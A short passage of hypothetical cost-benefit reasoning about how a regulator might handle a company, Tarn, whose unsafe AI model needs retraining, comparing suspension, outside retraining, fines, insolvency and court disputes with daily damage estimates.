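If Tarn refuses to do the work, suspending the model is clearly better than having outsiders retrain it. A suspension would cost about $383 million over the 45 days Tarn needs. Leaving the model online while outsiders retrained it would cause expected damage of $1.2 billion, and they might not produce a safe model. Taking it offline while they worked would still cost about $1 billion. A large enough fine might make Tarn start immediately, but leaving the model online for those 45 days would cause expected damage of $450 million.

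If Tarn is insolvent, keeping the model offline costs only $1.5 million a day. The regulator should keep it offline and let a buyer decide whether retraining is worthwhile, because spending $30 million of public money on an even chance of success would be hard to justify.

If Tarn disputes the duty to retrain, the regulator could suspend the model while a judge decides, since each day online is expected to cost more than a day offline. But the difference is only $1.5 million a day, and it depends on a guess about the damage. If a temporary filter stopped even a fifth of the attacks, the expected damage would fall to $8 million a day, and leaving the model online until the judge ruled would be slightly better.
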